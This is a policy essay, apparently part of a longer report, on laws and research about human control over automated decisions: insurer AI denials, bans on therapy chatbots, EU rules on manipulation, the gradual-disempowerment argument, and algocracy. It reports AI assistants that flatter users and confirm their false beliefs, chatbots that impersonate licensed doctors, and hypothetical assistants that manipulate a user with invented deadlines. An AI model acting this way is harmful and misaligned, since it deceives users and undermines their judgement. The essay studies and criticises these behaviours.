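American health insurers often decide in advance whether a treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has restricted their use of software in these decisions. According to the office of the senator who wrote the law, only "a licensed physician or other health care provider" competent to judge the case may deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

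About a quarter of health insurance claims in California were denied in 2024 (West Hawaii Today, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). There do not yet seem to be figures showing whether the state's new law against using AI as the basis for denials has changed that. The California Medical Association, a powerful doctors' group, sponsored the law and argued that AI should not have the final say (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024). Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, but their argument may still be right.

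The rule covers only decisions that hurt the patient, which makes it easier to defend even when the software is more accurate than the physician. Suppose software would wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 necessary treatments. If a physician has to confirm each refusal and catches just a quarter of the mistakes, 30 patients are wrongly refused instead of 40. Because she reviews only refusals, she cannot make patients worse off, however much less accurate she is than the software. The insurer will pay for some unnecessary treatment, which eventually raises premiums, but a missed cancer treatment is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

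The effect of reserving a decision to a physician depends on what the physician does before signing. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna, who formally made the decisions, had signed refusals in bulk, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Given the evidence on deference, even a slower reading may change little if the software's conclusion is at the top of the page.

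A signature should count as a decision only if the person has examined both the case and the software's output, and can explain the result without mentioning the software. An insurance regulator could test this by picking refusals at random and asking the physician who signed each one why the patient's request was refused. Criminal sentencing could reasonably require more, such as having the judge write down a provisional sentence and the reasons for it before seeing any recommendation.

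### AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The legislature passed it almost unanimously, partly in response to news reports of chatbots giving harmful advice, as Silverboard and Santana (2025) report in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*. Nobody may offer therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, the professional may not allow AI to:

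- "make independent therapeutic decisions"
- "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication"
- generate recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional"
- "detect emotions or mental states".

Professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If it records or transcribes a session, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use does not count. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

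The limit on treatment plans has the same weakness as California's law, because a therapist can approve a plan without thinking about it and an inspector cannot see whether that happened. The limit on talking to clients is much easier to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a chatbot is conducting a session.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers". A good enough chatbot could in principle meet that concern about quality, yet the Act gives software no way to qualify. If quality is the problem, prior approval fits it better than reserving the work for people. The Act also exempts peer support, in which people with experience of mental illness encourage one another. That exemption fits the relationship ground better than the quality one, since peer supporters need no clinical training.

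Self-help materials are also exempt if they "do not purport to offer therapy". A company that advertises a chatbot as therapy after testing it on depressed patients therefore breaks the law, while another company can probably offer an untested "wellness companion" that has much the same conversations. General assistants seem to fall outside the Act for a similar reason, although people also confide in them. The law may discourage the products with the most clinical evidence.

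Banning therapy chatbots could leave some people with no help, though people with money and a flexible job would usually still find a human therapist. Suppose 1,000 people in a county need therapy and its therapists can treat 600. For the other 400, the alternative to a chatbot is a waiting list. If the chatbot would help 120 of them and make 20 worse, a ban would protect the 20 but deprive the 120 of help. If the numbers were reversed, the ban would be right even for people with no other help. A legislature needs such figures before it can say whom a ban protects, and it has to count suicides separately from mild disappointments.

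*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) reports that Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned them by November 2026. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that Illinois and some other states have continued to regulate AI since President Trump warned them against it in late 2025. No fine under the Illinois Act appears to have become public.

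The best evidence of how providers respond comes from Pennsylvania, which is not one of the seven. In May 2026 the state sued the role-playing site Character.AI over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that when the newsroom Spotlight PA then tried other popular companion chatbots, those on five sites gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The lawsuit had evidently not persuaded those providers to stop their chatbots from impersonating doctors, which is much simpler than stopping them from giving anything that resembles therapy.

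### Keeping a list up to date

The European Commission has to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. In its first review, in May 2026, it examined whether any new practice undermined EU values and whether other EU laws left a gap. Most member states that took part saw no need for changes, mainly because they had little experience of the existing bans. One country asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should count as high-risk. The Commission answered that some are already medical devices, that the most harmful may fall under the existing bans, and that it would monitor the rest.

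Only new legislation can change the list, but that need not take long. In July the EU added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. The harm in that case was obvious, and the product had few defenders. A reservation that protects a profession's work may be much harder to remove once machines do that work well, and the Illinois Act has no expiry date and requires no review. A reservation can be permanent if it rests on the need for an author, because better software does not weaken that need. Reservations based on quality or on irreversible errors should expire unless the legislature renews them.

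AI agents raise the question of which actions people should not be able to delegate, even if they want to. The most specific proposal is Stefano Valente's *The Interposition Problem* (2026), an individual submission to Futurium, a European Commission website for public discussion. It is not Commission policy. Valente would sort actions by whether they can be undone, how much is at stake, how far they express who the user is, and whether there is time for a person to review them. Actions that are both irreversible and deeply personal would form a "non-delegable core", which an agent could not carry out on its own even with the user's consent.

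Valente wants the law to include at least four kinds of action in this core:

- irrevocable payments above a limit that the user chooses
- legal and contractual commitments
- irreversible medical decisions
- public statements with legal consequences or serious effects on a reputation.

In a reply to a commenter, Valente adds the creation of further agents.

The second item is far too broad. Ordering groceries creates a contract, but the order is neither irreversible nor an expression of who someone is, so it does not meet Valente's own test. An agent that had to ask before every purchase would also cause what Valente calls "confirmation fatigue", in which users approve everything without reading it. A rule that ignores consent is also hard to justify on grounds of autonomy, since someone whose illness makes paperwork exhausting may have excellent reasons to let an agent sign a routine contract.

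A narrower list could start from what people may not do through a human representative. German law, for example, does not let people marry or make a will through a representative, but it lets them authorise someone else to sign almost any contract. Legislatures drew those lines because marrying or making a will has to be the person's own act, and better software does not change that. Such a list would not stop an AI agent from emailing its user's resignation to an employer. For actions like that, it would be better to make agents ask first by default and let users change the setting, since whether to delegate a resignation is the user's decision.

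## Manipulation and dependence

Human oversight, rights of review and rules that reserve certain decisions for people all rely on someone's judgement to check what a system produces, so they do little when the system has already shaped that judgement. For example, an AI agent might have to ask its user before sending her resignation letter. This protects her decision only if the wish to resign is her own. If an assistant has spent a month talking her into it, she will approve the letter without hesitating.

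### A nurse who might resign

Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to leave her hospital job for one at a private clinic. The assistant persuades her if it gives reasons she can examine, such as the clinic's lack of night shifts and £4,000 higher annual pay. Persuasion can also appeal to her feelings. If she has mentioned crying before most shifts, the assistant may fairly remind her of that, because it bears on the decision.

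A nudge changes how a person's options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in *Nudge* (2008), specify that a nudge must not forbid any option or significantly change economic incentives. The assistant would nudge the nurse if it showed a large button for drafting a resignation letter above a small link for comparing the two jobs.

Manipulation gets around a person's judgement instead of informing it. *Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone decides. For example, an AI assistant might learn that a nurse panics about deadlines, while its provider earns a commission from a clinic with a vacancy. The assistant would manipulate her if it falsely told her that the vacancy closes at midnight.

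Influence may not have to be hidden to be manipulative, since people can notice that someone is making them feel guilty and still give in. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* sets a broader test. Legitimate influence works through processes that a person can in principle be aware of, judge against her own goals and contest, and it does not exploit knowledge of her weaknesses to bypass deliberation. A large button at the top of a screen passes this test if she can easily notice and ignore it, but fails if the provider chose that layout because exhausted people press whatever is at the top.

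Honest advice can make a person dependent as easily as manipulation can. The nurse relies on the assistant if she uses it often but could manage without it. She depends on it if she can no longer make such decisions, or get through an ordinary day, without asking it. Losing a skill such as mental arithmetic to a machine need not matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) count the loss of a skill as disempowering only when the person needs it to see her situation accurately or to act on her own values.

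### What Article 5(1)(a) and (b) prohibit

The EU AI Act's first two bans, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, have applied since February 2025. The manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), covers a system only if it meets three conditions, which concern its technique, its effect on behaviour and the resulting harm.

The ban covers only techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". An image that flashes too briefly to notice is subliminal, and an invented midnight deadline is deceptive. The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to language models, since a model may flatter people only because flattery earned good ratings in training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system can break the ban with techniques it learned this way, even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone.

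The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. This means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Such an effect is hard to prove for one person. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 nurses resign after using an honest assistant, and 110 of every 1,000 resign after using one that invents deadlines. The invented deadlines account for 30 of the 110 resignations, so there is only about a 27 percent chance that any one of those nurses resigned because of them. A nurse probably could not prove that the deadlines changed her decision, though a regulator with access to both groups could show the distortion.

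Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical and psychological health and on finances, and includes harm that accumulates over time. The provider need not have intended the harm. If the job at the clinic does not exist and the nurse loses her income, the harm is clear. But if assistants of this kind usually steer people into better jobs, the ban does not apply, even though she resigned because of a lie. Article 5 therefore protects people's welfare more than their autonomy.

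Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Again, the prohibition applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It might apply if the assistant targeted the nurse because she was deep in debt. Loneliness or exhaustion alone probably would not count, because anyone can experience either.

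| What the assistant does | Banned technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Prohibited under 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives honest reasons to resign, and the new job goes badly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Invents a deadline, and she loses her income | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a deadline, and the new job suits her | Yes | Yes | No | Only if harm was likely |
| Agrees with whatever she seems to want | Unclear | Unclear | Possible | Unclear |
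| Advises her well every day until she cannot decide alone | No | No | Unclear | No |

The last row shows the most important gap. The assistant has not tricked the nurse, and she cannot point to a decision she would have made differently. She may be grateful for its help, and would testify for the provider. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes a similar pattern with a child. An AI companion remembers that the child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and invites them to come back whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them the child may turn to the companion instead of to other people. The Act's high-risk duties do not close this gap, because its list of high-risk uses includes neither companionship nor life advice.

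### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of these problems is by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a research group called ACS. They analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, a nurse using an AI assistant might wrongly come to believe that her manager is plotting against her, adopt the assistant's view that loyalty is for fools, or send a resignation letter that doesn't say what she means. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's real values were, they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.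 One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

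The assistant rarely invented things outright. More often it agreed too readily, for example by replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed that the intelligence services were following them. Users usually asked for this sort of help, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and seldom objected to the answer. Some sent the assistant's words to a partner or relative, regretted it at once, and later told the assistant "It wasn't me".

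Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive user ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently acted on a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below average. Companies that train assistants on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested this with a preference model, which is software that predicts which answers people will favour and helps to train assistants. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers that the model favoured did not much change the share that were disempowering. The ratings alone would suggest a stronger effect, but the result also means that ordinary training did not remove the problem.

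The exact rates are uncertain. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent. The researchers warn against reading their figures as precise estimates. The broad pattern of far more risk in personal topics than in technical ones is more reliable than any single figure.

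### What conversation logs cannot show

Suppose the nurse asks whether to resign, the assistant tells her to, and she replies "perfect" and closes the app. The log would be the same whether she had decided weeks earlier and wanted reassurance or had been inclined to stay. It would not show whether she resigned or how she felt about it a year later. The researchers found signs of actual distortion, with false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

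The study examined each conversation separately, so it does not show how many people are affected. If everyone had 300 conversations a year and the severe ones occurred at random, about a fifth of users would have at least one a year. If a few people had nearly all the severe conversations, the share could be below one in a thousand. Dependence is even harder to detect, since it consists of what someone can no longer do without the assistant.

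The team also examined more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potential for distortion became more common. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. It isn't possible to tell from the logs which of these explains the rise.

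### Experiments on persuasion and loss of skill

Experiments can provide the comparison that logs lack. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an issue online with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was not significantly more persuasive than people.

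A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that personal information mattered less. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual added little. Models persuaded best when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. People can't check dozens of claims during a short chat, so what looks like rational argument may fail the Centre for Future Generations' test in practice.

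Persuasiveness is not a fault in itself, though. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory lowered believers' confidence in it by about 20 percent on average, and that the change lasted at least two months. These studies all measured opinions, mostly on public questions, among paid volunteers. They do not show how easily an assistant could persuade someone to leave a job. However, today's models are much more capable than the ones tested.

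There is less evidence on lost skill, but it is more worrying. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those with none, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot offered hints instead of answers did 127 percent better in practice and no worse in the exam, so the harm came from the chatbot's design more than from the use of AI.

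Experienced professionals may be affected too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But a drop of that size could lead to more deaths, so it is worth investigating in a randomised trial.

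### Rights over one's own mind

Several proposals would directly protect how people form judgements. One is cognitive liberty, a proposed right to control one's own mind. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) grounds this right in freedom of thought, which includes forming opinions without interference and keeping them private. Radsch proposes a ban on cognitive manipulation and a duty of loyalty, which would require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. The essay's claim that no clear restrictions exist is too strong for Europe, where Article 5 had applied for eleven months when the essay appeared. The duty of loyalty is more useful than the ban because it would forbid the clinic's secret commission without requiring proof of what the nurse was thinking.

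The Centre for Future Generations proposes a standard of cognitive integrity, which it defines as people's capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention, decision-making and emotional regulation, and to act on their own goals instead of being steered by external systems. Regulators would ask whether a specific feature works through a mechanism known to cause harm. They would not have to wait for someone to develop a diagnosable illness or prove that the product caused it. The think tank bases the standard on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, especially the rights to mental integrity and freedom of thought. But it acknowledges that these rights don't bind companies directly and that courts have not yet turned them into enforceable standards.

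*Improving Existing EU Policy To Preserve Cognitive Agency* (Gürtler, Yoldaş and colleagues, 2026), a brief published by the Slovak research institute KInIT, addresses citizens' ability to assess and revise their beliefs independently. It recommends wider definitions of manipulation and systemic risk in the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, more teaching of digital skills, and better access to platforms' data for researchers. Of these, data access would help most with the gaps in the Claude study, if it let outside researchers follow consenting users over time.

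Argentina may go further and give users of very large digital platforms several new "inalienable" rights. A bill to do so was introduced in the Chamber of Deputies on 20 February and is under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill for the protection of cognitive autonomy* (2026).

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. Article 10 would prohibit traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies would have a year to comply after the law took effect, and the Commission could fine some offenders up to 6 percent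 of worldwide turnover.

Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 does not require significant harm, so it could cover a lie that has good results. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for logging off might therefore break the law without selling them anything. A regulator would still have to decide whether a chatbot's interface includes its words or only the buttons around them.

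The proposal offers less protection against dependence. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. But *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) finds that Article 17, which covers autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions, mostly requires only an off switch. That helps people who already want to stop, but not the nurse who welcomes her dependence.

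The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, addresses dependence more directly, but only for minors. Companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a child said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh explains that memory makes a companion feel like a friend, but that the exception matters because a chatbot without memory could forget that a child mentioned suicide the night before.

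### Friction by design

A different approach is to make it slightly harder for users to go along with an assistant. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes "scaffolded cognitive friction", in which AI systems show users a structured disagreement instead of a single fluent answer. One system might play devil's advocate, and users would have to weigh the arguments themselves. The assistant could first ask the nurse which way she leans and why, then make the best case for the other side.

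Xu and colleagues used software to classify 1,223 research papers on how people interact with AI. Of the papers from early 2026, 67 percent favoured frictionless design and 13 percent defended human judgement. These figures describe what researchers are working on, but they do not show that friction helps, because the study did not test it on users. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because it tested a tutor that withholds answers, which is a form of friction.

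*The Right to Friction* (Valente, 2026) proposes giving users a legal right to ask an AI system for counterargument and challenge. The proposal is modest and sensible, but the formula behind it is flawed. It measures harm by multiplying the missing friction at each moment by the user's level of autonomy and adding up the results over time. People with little autonomy would therefore accumulate harm more slowly, although Valente argues that they accumulate it fastest.

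Friction also has drawbacks. Someone looking for the nearest pharmacy does not need a counterargument, and Sharma and colleagues warn that putting empowerment first could delay help for a person in acute crisis. Friction makes the most sense for serious personal decisions that can wait a day, and when users can turn it off.

### Vagueness, paternalism and free speech

A provider can reasonably complain that it does not know when attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh concedes that the boundary is far from clear and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Vague standards are common in law. English courts, for example, have long set aside contracts for "undue influence" without an exact threshold. But large fines require clearer warning. The Digital Fairness Act provides this by blacklisting ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and repeated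 pressure to reverse a choice. A similar list for AI companions could include pleading with users not to leave.

The DSA Observatory (2026) would make traders prove that their designs do not exploit vulnerable people. This is reasonable for a company that already runs experiments on millions of users, but a small firm may have no way to produce that proof. Large companies say that no new rules are necessary. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that manipulative designs spread despite that law because regulators needed complex legal assessments to show that a design was unfair.

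The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, because users rate many of the worrying conversations highly. Sharma and colleagues accept that this could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. A rating given in the moment is weak evidence of what a person would endorse on reflection, but that doesn't entitle a regulator to decide for her. Changing the default would respect her choice better than a ban. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58 percent of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in its consultation favoured letting consumers opt in. Argentina's "inalienable" rights raise the same issue. They would be welcome if they stop companies from hiding a waiver in their terms of service but still let an adult choose a companion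 that remembers everything.

Free speech is a stronger objection to some of these measures than to others. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics of the Australian plan call it an "Orwellian" system of censorship. The Centre for Future Generations replies that protecting the mind enforces fundamental rights, and that freedom of expression includes the right to receive information. That doesn't settle the matter, because a government could use a broad ban on manipulation against arguments it dislikes. KInIT's proposal to extend the definition to harms to "information environments" carries that risk, since officials might have to judge what the public ought to believe. Rules about hidden sponsors, invented deadlines and pleas not to log off are much safer, because the assistant could still argue that the nurse should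 resign and she could still hear the argument.

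## Democratic control over automated government

The measures discussed so far mostly protect individuals. A person can receive an explanation, a human review and protection from manipulation, and still have no say in the rules a system applies to everyone.

Suppose a city council decides that its 500 vacant flats a year should go to the people in greatest need. A contractor builds a model that measures need by how much an applicant is likely to cost the health services without rehousing, and retrains it every year. The model treats similar applicants alike, applicants receive reasons, and a housing officer corrects mistakes on appeal. After five years, the share of flats going to families with children has fallen from 60 to 35 percent, because single people with chronic illnesses cost the health services more. The new priority may be defensible, but no councillor proposed it and voters had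 no chance to reject it. A new council that wanted to put families first might find that the contract forbids changes and that the officers who used to rank applicants have left.

Each applicant received a fair decision, so any complaint must be about legitimacy, meaning public bodies' rightful authority to impose their decisions on people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. The best-known argument on the subject does engage with that work.

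### Danaher's argument about algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people can do within that system. Officials in an algocracy may still sign every decision.

His model is an argument by David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a procedure must be justifiable to the people it governs, in terms they can understand. Danaher puts software in the place of the experts:

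1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher defends the first premise by arguing that both outcomes and procedures matter. If only outcomes mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedures mattered, no one could criticise a respectful process that reliably led to disaster. People must understand more than the fact that a tax system picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every technical detail.

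Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where software stores each item wherever there is a free shelf. The workers know what the system is for, but cannot find a book without its directions. He expects public decisions to become similarly hard to follow, because companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers cannot fully explain, and new programs are built on old ones until nobody can understand the whole. If a few programmers still understand it, power has passed to them, and the result is again epistocracy.

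The second premise is not true of all software. A published pension formula, for example, is easier to understand than the habits of a thousand caseworkers. The premise is most convincing for programs built on other programs, which might each be simple but hard to understand in combination. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, since participation can shrink and still be sufficient. Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, which may catch tax evaders an understaffed agency would miss and may be less biased than officials. But he doubts any single way of keeping people involved would be enough.

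Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so Volkov concludes that critics need a new argument against rule by algorithm. This is a serious problem for a theory about software that governs alone, but it matters less for the housing model, because the councillors who bought it still have obligations to the city's residents, including a duty to know what policy they are carrying out.

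### Opaque officials and consenting voters

Government was hard to understand long before it used computers. United Nations University's *Rational opacity* observes that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) adds that bureaucracies make populations easier for a state to see, but also create opacity that only skilled specialists can manage. The reasons officials give for their decisions can also mislead. In a 2010 review of research on judges, Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Ludwig Sporer described bail decisions in which judges said they had weighed many factors but had mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

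An opaque bureaucracy still has one advantage over opaque software, because the people in it can leak documents, testify or refuse to go along. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated systems can shield ministers from the effects of their own policies, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints Robodebt produced. The second claim gives officials too much credit, since Robodebt's administrators heard many complaints and carried on. But if a scheme needs thousands of officials to send out doubtful debts by hand, any of them might object.

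A different reply is that voters can consent to a system they do not understand. They already elect governments that run nuclear power stations, and few voters study the details of any policy, because one vote is so unlikely to change the result. If a party promises to let a model allocate housing and wins, it seems undemocratic to disregard the voters' choice.

The reply works only as long as voters can change their minds. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares automation to electing representatives, which is democratic because citizens can still understand, criticise and replace them. Some people must be able to build the systems, others to interpret them, those affected to challenge them, and institutions to revise them, but not everyone has to be an expert. Suppose voters approve the housing model in 2027 and in 2031 elect a council that opposes it. If the city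 needs eight years to hire and train new housing officers, the 2027 vote will bind two later councils that never agreed to it.

This suggests judging democratic control by whether journalists, opposition politicians and outside experts can find out what rule an algorithm applies, and whether a newly elected majority can replace it within one term. That test is more practical than asking whether the average voter understands the algorithm.

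### Gradual disempowerment

Elections are only one reason that governments pay attention to the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions also serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
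2. People keep them that way explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively.
5. Each loss makes others more likely. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby for laws that let it automate more.
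6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, which in the extreme would threaten their survival.

For this to happen, each company or ministry only has to adopt whatever works best, under pressure from competitors that have already done so, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

Automation could make the state less dependent on workers' taxes and on the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials. Wages have made up about 60 percent of national income in the United States for over a century. At that share, if a government taxes all income at the same rate, a strike by a quarter of the workforce costs it roughly 15 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If wages fall to 20 percent of income, the same strike costs it 5 percent. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. In October 1989, East German forces in Leipzig let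 about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the government fell within weeks. Automated forces might carry out their orders without hesitating. Officials can use their discretion to soften a harsh rule, but they cannot do so once software applies it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI companies to support people who lose their wages could make the political problem worse. The state would no longer depend on these people for revenue, but they would depend on the state for everything. Such a state would resemble rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and can ignore their citizens. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass such taxes now, before they lose the incentive to look after anyone. Acting early is sensible, but the tax would itself make governments more dependent on AI revenue.

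### Critics, and what would count as evidence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes whose author calls them very rough, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems do what their owners want, income that used to go to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are human. The author also finds it hard to see why the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would let competition take away their control when their own AI advisers could warn them. The author guesses that all humans losing power, even though AI is technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

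This is a good objection to the claim about humanity, but it does little to reassure anyone concerned about democracy. Citizens who lived at the discretion of a few hundred owners and officials would be dominated in Pettit's sense, even if they lived well.

According to the same notes, a slow process leaves time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, new political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a bank. Jedlička is surely right that a society would not lose most of its jobs quietly. But the timing of the opposition matters, because a strike has much more force while the employer still needs the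 strikers.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this view. They do little paid work and could not overthrow a government, yet democracies treat them fairly well, largely because they vote. But workers may also support pensioners because their own parents are among them and because most workers expect to draw a pension one day. Nobody yet knows whether votes would still protect people if hardly anyone's labour were needed.

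Rentier states provide the nearest historical evidence, and it is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil or mineral wealth to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. Norway stayed democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. If the parallel holds, existing democracies may be safer than the theory suggests, and it would be wise to strengthen their institutions before the money arrives.

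Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of national income, the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and security forces. These would show the extent of automation, but a country could score highly on all of them and still be well governed by its citizens. Countries where labour's share of tax revenue falls sharply would provide more direct evidence. If their governments still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would count against the theory. Researchers could also record how often newly elected governments try to end or change automated systems, and how often they succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of regaining it, so failed attempts at reversal would be the most worrying sign.

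### Authorisation by law

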